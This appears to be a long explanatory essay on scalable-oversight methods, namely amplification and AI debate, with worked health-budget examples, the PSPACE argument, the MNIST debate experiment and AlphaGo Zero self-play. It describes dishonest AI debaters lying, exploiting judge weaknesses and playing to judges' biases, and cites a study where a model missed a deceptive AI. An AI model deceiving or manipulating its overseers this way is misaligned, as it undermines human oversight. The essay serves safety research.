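Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a system made of good parts must be good. He imagines a large bureaucracy in which each person works for one day on a small piece of a problem and nobody sees the whole. These people can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. Someone who judges how much a later year of life is worth cannot object to closing a clinic if they don't know that their judgment will lead to the closure.

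Christiano replies that bad aims come from particular pressures in a system, so the task is to combine the parts without adding such pressures. He thinks experiments on concrete tasks could settle much of the disagreement. He also raises a difficult case himself in *Capability amplification*, in which a group of people must write a textbook on general relativity although none of them has encountered calculus and each works for only a day. The group would have to understand something that none of its members understands.

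A further objection comes from a view in ethics that philosophers call holism. G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against an action in another. For example, saving money usually counts in a health programme's favour, but not if the programme saves it by turning away disabled patients. If this is how moral reasons work, H cannot judge each consideration separately and then add up the results.

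Shin and colleagues' tasks show how correct parts can produce a wrong answer. To add 1160 and 2245, their method splits the numbers into blocks and finds that 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both sums are correct, but joined they give 33105 instead of 3405. The researchers could filter out such cases because they knew when a carry would occur. Another task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The longest run in 01111 has four 1s and the longest in 11200 has two, but joining the strings produces a run of six. The model's accuracy on this task was high overall, but close to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than any run in either part.

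The calculation for the health budget carries a similar risk, because it assumes that one patient's gain has the same value whatever happens to everyone else. Suppose programme B serves a district that lost each of the last three funding decisions. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own. Any injustice would lie in the pattern, which no subquestion about patients or years would reveal.

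H could add a subquestion about the pattern. Askell's slides give a similar example from computer security, with one subtask on attacks on servers, another on attacks on routers, and a third on how the attacks might interact. H also sees the answers together and can make an overall judgement instead of adding up scores. This is a good reply when H can state the interaction in words or take in all the answers at once. It is less convincing when the whole is too large for one person to grasp, which is the situation amplification is meant for.

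*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes leaving such tasks whole and dividing the supervision by expertise, so that each expert rules out answers they know are wrong. A statistician could reject an implausible forecast for programme B, and a lawyer could reject a plan that breaks the law. If the experts rule out neither A nor B, the authority still has to weigh one against the other.

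### The question nobody asks

Adding a subquestion about the pattern works only if H thinks of it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a group deciding whether to hire someone whose name sounds black. None of them wants to be racist, and it never occurs to them that they might be. They split the decision into smaller questions, and each answer is slightly prejudiced. They would have seen the mistake if someone had asked whether the name was affecting their judgement.

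The same could happen with the health budget if programme B treated people with drug addictions. H might judge B's forecasts slightly less reliable and its patients slightly less likely to benefit, without asking whether the diagnosis had influenced those judgements. X would then learn both the biased answers and a way of splitting the question that hides the bias.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of a missing subquestion. The researchers had a model split questions into an average of about nine subtasks and asked people to help with those where its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but brought no gain on any of three sets of questions about deception. For a conversation that included gardening advice, the model wrote subtasks about gardening but none about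 whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was what the researchers wanted to know. Fuller answers about gardening would not have exposed the deception. The samples were small, however, and a person might have split the task better than the model did.

Irving expected people to need a fair amount of training to split questions completely, and he was not confident that training would be enough. He said that Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller preferred to begin with a question about method, such as what would be a good way to decide. For the health budget, H might then ask what usually goes wrong in such decisions, and so check for prejudice against the patients. Irving thought this approach could become messy, with questions about how to choose the questions.

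Another remedy, from his slides, is to train the Questioner to look for inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies instead of imitating the subquestions people write. The Questioner could then ask whether the Answerer would rate programme B differently if the patients had a different illness. This makes amplification more like debate, where an opponent has a reason to raise the question H missed.

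## Setting up the debate and judging it

Debate relies on an opponent who gains by raising overlooked questions to find them. If prejudice against patients with drug addictions has lowered the forecasts for programme B, the debater defending B can win by pointing this out.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate, which Irving and colleagues described in 2018, has five steps:

1. Two debaters see the same question.
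2. Each debater states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Without the word "useful", a debater could win by reciting irrelevant facts. The word also makes values part of the judgment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that if the question is what someone should do, the useful answer is the right action, so a good debate has to discuss ethics as well as strategy.

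A debater that has to state its answer first is committed to defending it. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of this commitment using handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The honest program, which argued for the true digit, won 88.9% of debates when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the opponent did not have to.

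Some of the rules would seem odd in a debate between people. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through loses, even if the new answer is better. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and ignoring the rest. The second rule keeps debates short but works badly for some arguments. If the case for programme B consists of five weak reasons that are persuasive together, an opponent can win by refuting the weakest, even though most of the case remains. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, so this would need testing.

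### Why lying should be harder

The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The reasoning is that a false answer needs support, and every supporting statement has to fit facts that the opponent can bring up.

Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people arguing about a photograph that the judge could not see, and the honest player usually won. In their illustration, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would reach the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

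The claim holds only under certain conditions. The judge must have something to check. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The debaters must also be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this condition. Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, which may be impossible if the argument is long enough.

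The last condition concerns the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that there may be a threshold above which debate improves people's judgment and below which it makes it worse. Judges who correct a bias once someone points it out become less biased, but those who like having it confirmed give both debaters a reason to play to it and may end up more biased. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

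*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on factual questions. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements. Debate can therefore help people change their minds in the right direction, although more than 40% of the final answers were still wrong. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others.

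### How one line of argument can stand for many

If each debater has ten sensible things to say at every turn, a debate of six statements can go a million different ways. The judge reads only one of them, but it is informative because each debater chose statements to do the most damage to the other side's case.

Suppose the case for programme A rests on 243 small judgements, arranged in a tree that splits three ways at each of five levels, and one of them is wrong. A judge who checked one at random would almost certainly miss the mistake, but an opponent who knows where it is can lead the debate there in five choices. If a strong opponent attacks the case and the judge finds no mistake at the end, the judgements that never came up are probably sound too, because the opponent would have led the debate to a bad one.

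The last step depends on a good opponent. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that a transcript is evidence only if the losing side would have raised any serious criticism that existed. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans. One black swan would refute the claim, but the debater wins anyway if the opponent is too weak to find one.

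A debater can sometimes win without knowing where the opponent's mistake is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either picks one to debate or shows that her case is too sensitive to small errors. In the paper's example, both sides agree that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or not support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one at random. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can then win by objecting that her case is too sensitive to error.

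If the sub-claims need splitting too, Bob's chance of catching Alice shrinks with each level. At three levels with a 1 in 4 chance at each, he succeeds in 1 debate out of 64, so about 200 debates would catch her with 96% probability. Checking everything could mean examining 99 × 99 × 99 sub-claims, or nearly a million. For claims that split in this stable way, Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The proof requires everyone to agree beforehand on how the sub-claims combine. A majority of papers may be a fair test of a statistical assumption, but people have not agreed on how many moral intuitions a principle has to fit.

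### A debate that ends in a fact

The health authority's choice shows what a judge can and cannot settle. Alice defends programme A and Bob defends programme B.

Bob opens by saying that B would give its 40 patients a total of 1,200 life-years, while A would give its 100 patients 1,000. Alice replies that 40% of B's patients abandon treatment at once and gain nothing. Only 24 people would benefit, so B would yield 24 × 30 = 720 life-years. Bob suggests giving the 16 empty places to other patients. Alice points to the contract, which requires the authority to pay for each course of treatment at enrolment and does not let it transfer the place. Bob has no answer and concedes.

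The judge can look up the drop-out rate in the trial report, read the clause in the contract and do the multiplication without medical training. The judge also does not have to decide how much later years of life are worth. B's 24 remaining patients would gain 240 years within their first ten years and 480 after that. B would therefore be the better option only if a later year counted for more than 1.58 times as much as an earlier one, a view almost nobody holds.

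The same debate shows why lying is risky. If Alice had made up the drop-out figure, Bob could have asked for the source. Exaggerating would be safer, because some patients probably do drop out. But if the real rate were 10%, B would still yield 36 × 30 = 1,080 life-years, and Bob could win by agreeing that patients leave and correcting the number. The two totals are equal when one patient in six drops out, so strong debaters would soon argue about whether the rate is above or below that.

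The judge leans first towards B, then towards A, then perhaps back towards B until the contract comes up. The debate should therefore end when the losing debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, or when the debaters reach the limit, rather than as soon as the judge feels sure. If every new statement is still reversing the judge's opinion at the limit, the debate has not worked. Irving and colleagues point out that researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

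### A debate that ends in a conflict of values

Now suppose that every patient completes treatment and both debaters accept the totals of 1,000 and 1,200 life-years. Alice argues for helping many people a little, and Bob argues for helping fewer people a lot because this adds more life overall.

Alice and Bob disagree about whether it is better to give three people their first 10 extra years of life or to give another 20 to two people who already have 10 extra. Bob says that anyone given 10 years would pay a great deal for 20 more. Alice agrees, but says that people who pay for their own later years aren't taking anything from someone who would otherwise get none. Neither has lied, and the judge has no trial report to consult.

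The judge can still test each side's principle on simpler cases. Alice can remind the judge that judging by totals alone means preferring 60 more years for one person to one more year for each of 59 people. Bob can point out that the case for A requires a later year to be worth less than three quarters of an earlier one, and ask whether the judge believes that. A firm view on either point can decide the debate, much as the drop-out rate did. Unlike the drop-out rate, though, views about the value of a later year vary from judge to judge.

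If the judge is still undecided, a verdict for B shows only that this judge leans towards totals. Training on the verdict would reward the debater for choosing B, although Alice made no mistake that Bob could have exposed. Even if lies are easier to refute than to tell, that does not help when both sides are telling the truth. The debate has at least made the disagreement precise, and the authority could put the question about later years to the public.

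### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with H, a program that reads a question and the debate and outputs yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Each statement added to the debate lets H settle harder questions.

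| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: H can solve the problem alone |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: H can check a solution that someone else finds |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: H can check a claim against any single reply |
| A polynomial number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice, who argues for yes, chooses the statements marked ∃, and Bob chooses those marked ∀. The last formula means that Alice has a winning strategy. She has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H says yes.

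PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result already puts every PSPACE problem into the form of the last formula, which describes a debate.

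Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500 and 73 above. If Alice claims there are 169, she has to give a wrong count for at least one half. Bob picks that half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number, and doubling the range would add only one round.

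The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem such a debate can decide, the amount of the transcript the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed amount of reading.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a model may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. They think advanced AI will probably have an advantage over people because it has learned more about the world, but that it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems.

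They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but if the judge gets k debates wrong, every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually cause only about k mistakes. For another set of problems, opposing debaters cannot learn the answer, but cooperating debaters learn it after a small, fixed number of mistakes.

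The analogy is also limited for ethical questions. The theorem takes H as given, and H determines what counts as the right answer. A judge who counts every life-year equally and one who gives later years half weight are different programs. Optimal play would lead to B with one and to A with the other, and the theorem would hold in both cases.

### An opponent in place of the questioner

Debate grew out of amplification. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had thought about training one model to explain answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. When AlphaGo showed how strong a program could become at a competitive game, he saw that if each model looked for flaws in the one before it, the chain would become a game between two players.

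Both methods need something to answer, something to choose what to examine next, and something to decide.

| Task | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Answerer | One debater |
| Choose what to examine next | A person, or a Questioner that copies a person | The opposing debater |
| Decide the result | Checker | Judge |

The main difference, shown in the middle row, is that a person in amplification has to split the question completely, while an opponent in debate only has to find the wrong part of the answer and does not copy people's questions. Irving thought this made debate "cognitively kinder" to the people involved.

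A debater can also say anything, whereas Irving expects a person to split a question into perhaps two to ten parts. If there are 1,000 ways to spend the health budget, Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. A person who narrowed them down by comparing pairs would need a tree with about ten levels. But debate depends more on how strong the model is. If Bob can't think of the better option, it never comes up, while a careful person working through the tree might reach it.

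In theory, amplification and debate can solve the same problems, because PSPACE can be defined either through games of polynomial length or through splitting a problem to polynomial depth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly compares debate to splitting tasks among people, since a debate also narrows to a claim that someone can easily verify. In practice, debate is easier to try out. Barnes told Filan that simulating a tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, because none of them should know the whole context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

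### Choosing the rules

In the 2018 game, debaters choose their own sides. Irving and colleagues prefer this because no debater has to defend a falsehood, so training does not explicitly teach deception. Experiments usually assign sides so that researchers know which debater is lying and can measure how often the truth wins. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the models had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. On a moral question, assigning sides also guarantees that an unpopular view gets a defender. If both debaters could choose, and both expected the judge to favour programme B, programme A might have no defender.

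Assigning sides does not always produce a real disagreement. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to reasoning that fitted its side.

Taking turns lets each debater respond to the latest point, but it can give an advantage to whoever speaks first or last. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. Simultaneous turns treat both sides alike, but Irving and colleagues warn that they may make the game noisier and harder to learn. The alternative is to hold the debate twice, reversing the order the second time, which doubles the judge's reading.

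Letting the judge ask questions can prevent misunderstandings. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not realise this, so never corrected it, and lost. In the next debate the judge was allowed to ask questions, which fixed the problem. But questions also reveal what the judge believes, which a debater could use to exploit the judge's biases. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that experiments should still give debaters as much information as possible. A method that is safe only when debaters know little about the judge may fail against stronger debaters.

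Short statements are easier to follow, and Carro and colleagues set a limit of 100 words per turn to keep people's attention. Irving and colleagues add that short statements may also protect against manipulation. A very capable system might be able to manipulate a person through text, but probably not in one short sentence. If it needs several, the opponent has time to point out what it is doing.

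Short statements can also be ambiguous. Bob might say that programme B "treats 40 patients" and mean 40 who enrol when he describes its size, but 40 who complete the course when he calculates the life-years. Barnes described a form of cross-examination to Filan as a remedy. The system saves a copy of Bob when he makes the statement, and Alice can later ask that copy what he meant. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it cannot fit its answer to what would now help Bob. If it answers inconsistently, Alice can show this to the judge. If it settles on one meaning, she can attack the part of the argument that depends on the other meaning.

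A debater can also concede. One of Askell's slides for the Future of Life Institute shows a debate about which bicycle to buy, in which one side says that its road bike is easier to ride on the local hills and the other replies "I concede." Conceding saves the judge's time, but a losing debater has little reason to do it. If only the verdict counts, it does better to keep trying arguments that will probably fail, including misleading ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 and give the opponent the opposite score, so that a desperate move would usually lower the debater's score.

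Debaters may also waste time by steering the debate towards irrelevant issues. Barnes and her colleagues therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose what to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding anything.

### Winning by showing that a question is open

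Debate cannot establish an answer to some questions. If the judge always had to choose between two answers, debaters would learn to sound certain about either one, so Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If the argument were not required, a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody knows.

In the conflict over values, Alice could stop defending programme A and argue instead that the choice depends on whether a later year is worth three quarters of an earlier one, and that reasonable people disagree about this. To beat her, Bob would have to find a reason to favour B that people on both sides of that disagreement would accept. In the debate about drop-outs, an appeal to reasonable disagreement would fail because the trial report settles the matter.

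It is difficult to set how easily judges should be persuaded that a question is open. If they are persuaded too easily, the best strategy is to doubt everything, and debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues point out that people would notice this failure but might not notice the opposite one, in which a question really is open and the debater who says so loses.

Judges can also express doubt. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of naming a winner, so a confusing or undecidable debate could end close to 50%. Debate can therefore be useful for oversight without settling every question, as long as judges are not confidently wrong. Irving and Askell also allow ties, which they expect to be common between strong debaters if telling the truth is the best strategy, because anyone who disagreed with a true answer would lose.

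A verdict that the question is open is more useful to the health authority than false certainty, because it shows that more medical evidence won't settle the choice.

### Using the trained system

After training by self-play, the system does not have to debate every question. It opens any debate by stating an answer, so a user can take that answer and stop. A user who wants more confidence can have the system run perhaps 1,000 debates on the same question, with the judge model deciding each one, and see which answer holds up best. In the third option, which Irving considered the most interesting, the user acts as the judge, follows several lines of argument and learns why one answer is better than another.

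The same system can also choose actions, by debating what to do next at each step, or write long documents. If each debater drafts a 300-page health plan, the judge does not have to read both. A debater only has to point to the page where the other plan hides the closure of a clinic. If debaters can reliably win by exposing such flaws, each does best to write a plan without them.

Taking the first answer requires the least effort, and it may be enough for a question with a checkable answer. For the health budget, the authority would receive the answer "B" without learning the most important part, which is that B depends on counting a later year as worth more than three quarters of an earlier one. That weighting came from whoever judged the training debates. In a live debate, the authority's own decision-maker would see the question of how to weight later years and could answer it differently.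 Irving said he would prefer to use very capable systems for slow decisions of this kind, where people have time to take part.

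## Training by self-play: the analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Debaters are meant to improve by practising against copies of themselves. The main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the AI company DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human experts and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules.

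AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, f, with adjustable numbers θ. The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first output, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. A search consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move a with the highest total of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

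U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average forecast for the positions that the search has reached through move a.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to move a.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all moves from that position.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

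Suppose c_puct is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average forecast of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.5, so that move's total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. It has tried another move only 9 times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.25. The search tries the second move next because its total is higher, even though its average is lower. As a move's visits increase, its bonus U shrinks and its average matters more.

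When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. It then records the result, z, for each position as 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

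Training adjusts θ to reduce the following loss, which measures how far the network's outputs were from the search result and the actual winner:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the forecast. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. If the search splits 70 to 30 between two moves, the second term is 0.69 when p splits evenly and 0.61 when p matches the search. The third term penalises large values in θ, and c sets the size of the penalty. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that this prevents overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples.

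The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves to learn from. Over three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it then won a match against that version by 100 games to 0.

A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The rating without search was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search. Training had therefore made the network strong on its own, but it played far better with search.

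### Christiano's analogy: search as amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017, Paul Christiano compared this cycle to amplification. The search amplifies the network by using it many times to find a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then distils the search by teaching p to predict the result without the 1,600 simulations. In amplification, a person working with several copies of the model takes the place of the search.

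Both are closely related to a general method called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) compares the method's training step to a person building intuition by studying example problems, and its search step to using that intuition to analyse new ones. Researchers now apply the same cycle to language models, as in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026).

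Christiano was interested in the analogy because of safety. Most reinforcement learning maximises a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. He instead describes AlphaGo Zero as repeatedly applying an improvement method until it no longer changes the network's choices. If someone found a method that made a model more capable without corrupting its aims, the same cycle could produce a powerful and trustworthy system.

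Tree search would not be such a method outside Go. One commenter on the post explained that search maximises whatever formula it is given, and that if the formula is imperfect, maximising it hard enough leads away from what people wanted. Christiano hopes that thinking for longer, with help, would be safer, provided that the model starts with aims close enough to the right ones.

Christiano's summary of the algorithm differs from the paper by Silver and colleagues in a few places. He writes that p and v both learn by supervised learning, meaning from examples with answers supplied, and that search picks the moves "once we have these two functions". This could suggest that learning comes before search, as in the original AlphaGo. But AlphaGo Zero searches from its first random game, and Silver and colleagues describe its training as reinforcement learning alone. Christiano also mentions rollouts,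 which are quick simulated games played to the end to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero's search does not use them.

The first difference is partly a matter of vocabulary, because the network does copy a target within a single update, and *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* calls the equivalent step imitation learning. None of these points undermines the analogy, which only requires the search and the network to improve together during training.

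### Irving's analogy: debate as a game

Geoffrey Irving drew a different lesson from Go. He told the Future of Life Institute he had worried that amplification might waste so much effort splitting questions that people would choose faster, less safe methods. AlphaGo encouraged him because it got strong results from an explicit tree search, and the search improved its training examples. Irving said "AlphaGo", but AlphaGo Zero was the first version to use search during training. The program's success also suggested to him that the chain of explanations he had been considering could become a contest between two players.

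Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. A beginner cannot tell whether a Go move recommended by AlphaZero is good. But the beginner can ask a second copy for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends. Anyone who knows the rules can then count the score. In this sense, AlphaZero is already a debate system in which the rules of Go serve as the judge.

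In a debate, the statements are the moves, the transcript so far is the position, and the verdict is the final score. As in Go, both players can start with random moves and improve together.

Irving also wanted a two-player zero-sum game because an algorithm can find optimal strategies for small games of this kind in polynomial time. Researchers know of no such algorithm for games with more players or for games in which both sides can gain. Card games like poker are harder too, because players cannot see each other's hands.

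Irving defended using a contest to look for the right answer by comparing debate to Go. Every game of Go has a loser, he argued, but over many games the players learn together which moves are best. He hoped that debaters competing for verdicts would discover the best answers in the same way.

Search plays a smaller part in Irving's analogy than in Christiano's. A debater could explore possible replies before making each statement, but it could also learn from the judge's verdicts alone. In 2019, Irving did not know whether debaters would need tree search or ordinary language-model training would be enough.

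| Part of AlphaGo Zero | Counterpart in amplification | Counterpart in debate |
|---|---|---|
| The network | The model, X | The debater |
| A board position | A question | The question and the statements so far |
| The tree search | A person helped by copies of X | Exploring possible replies, which is optional |
| What the network learns from | The person's final answer | The verdict |
| The rules that decide the winner | No direct counterpart | The judge or judge model |

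### The first experiment: handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. In each debate, an honest and a dishonest debater, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing the same total number of pixels to the judge. The researchers kept the judge unchanged throughout the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers, and a real debate is supposed to work without them.

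| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie not fixed | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns use different rules. When the lie was not fixed, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the dishonest debater won if the judge picked any wrong one. A pixel that suggested both an 8 and a 9 helped the dishonest debater, who could wait to see which lie worked better. When the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, the judge had the easier task of comparing only the two named digits. The dishonest debater could still choose the lie that best suited the image, so the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded.

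The version without a fixed lie is therefore the fairest comparison with random pixels, since the judge chooses among the same ten options in both. In that version, debate still raised accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four.

Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and no fixed lie, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With a fixed lie, the gap was smaller: it won 90.4% moving second and 87.4% moving first.

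These debaters chose each pixel by running 10,000 simulations of a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's, but they had not been trained to debate. With no trained network to suggest promising pixels, the search gave every pixel the same starting probability. It could also run the judge directly on any set of pixels to get the verdict. The experiment shows that the honest debater usually wins this game when both sides play well, but it does not test whether training by self-play would produce debaters who play that well.

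The honest debater had an advantage because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the true digit than for a false one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the 5's lower curve. The other reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered, but in debates they were concentrated on images it took for an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably came from a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Under that rule, the honest debater could not prove that an image was not an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. The dishonest debater's search had found this weakness in the judge and the rules without being programmed to look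 for it.

### The judge model in self-play

AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games against itself because a computer can score them instantly. If a person took five minutes to judge each debate, judging the same number of debates would take over 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. Self-play at anything like this scale needs a judge model trained on a sample of human verdicts.

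With a judge model in place, training follows a similar cycle. Two copies of the debater argue, the judge model picks a winner, and training makes the winner's statements more likely. If the debaters also use a tree search, they depend on the judge model even more. A search with 1,600 simulations for each of six statements would need 9,600 forecasts of how the debate might end, which is too many to ask of a person in every debate.

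Irving and colleagues expect the judge model to need less data than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check the judge model's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. They have to keep checking throughout training, because as the debaters improve, they will produce arguments unlike the ones the judge model learned from.

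Irving raised a difficulty with this plan in the Future of Life Institute interview. If a judge model must reason about values as well as a person does before it can train good debaters, developers have to solve much of the original problem before the first debate. He hoped that checking whether one statement follows from another would be easier than long reasoning, but called the question unresolved. In the health budget example, checking whether B's totals add up is easy, but predicting how a thoughtful person would weigh one patient's later years against another's early years may not be.

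### Where Go stops being a guide

In Go, v forecasts the winner, and the rules then determine who won. In a debate about ethics, the debater forecasts the judge model's verdict, which predicts a person's verdict, which is an imperfect guide to what that person would conclude after full reflection. Self-play directly corrects only the debater's forecast. More human verdicts can correct the judge model's predictions, but no amount of practice shows how far a person's verdict is from their considered view.

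Even in Go, the usual scoring rules do not give a clear result if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a stricter scoring system. A debate about the health budget can also stop while the value of later years is still in dispute, but there is no stricter system of ethics that everyone would accept for deciding such cases.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that someone always wins a game of Go, even if both players make terrible moves. That result provides a real check on the program's forecasts. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the later experiments on algorithmic puzzles. OpenAI similarly describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and amplification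 as building one from scratch.

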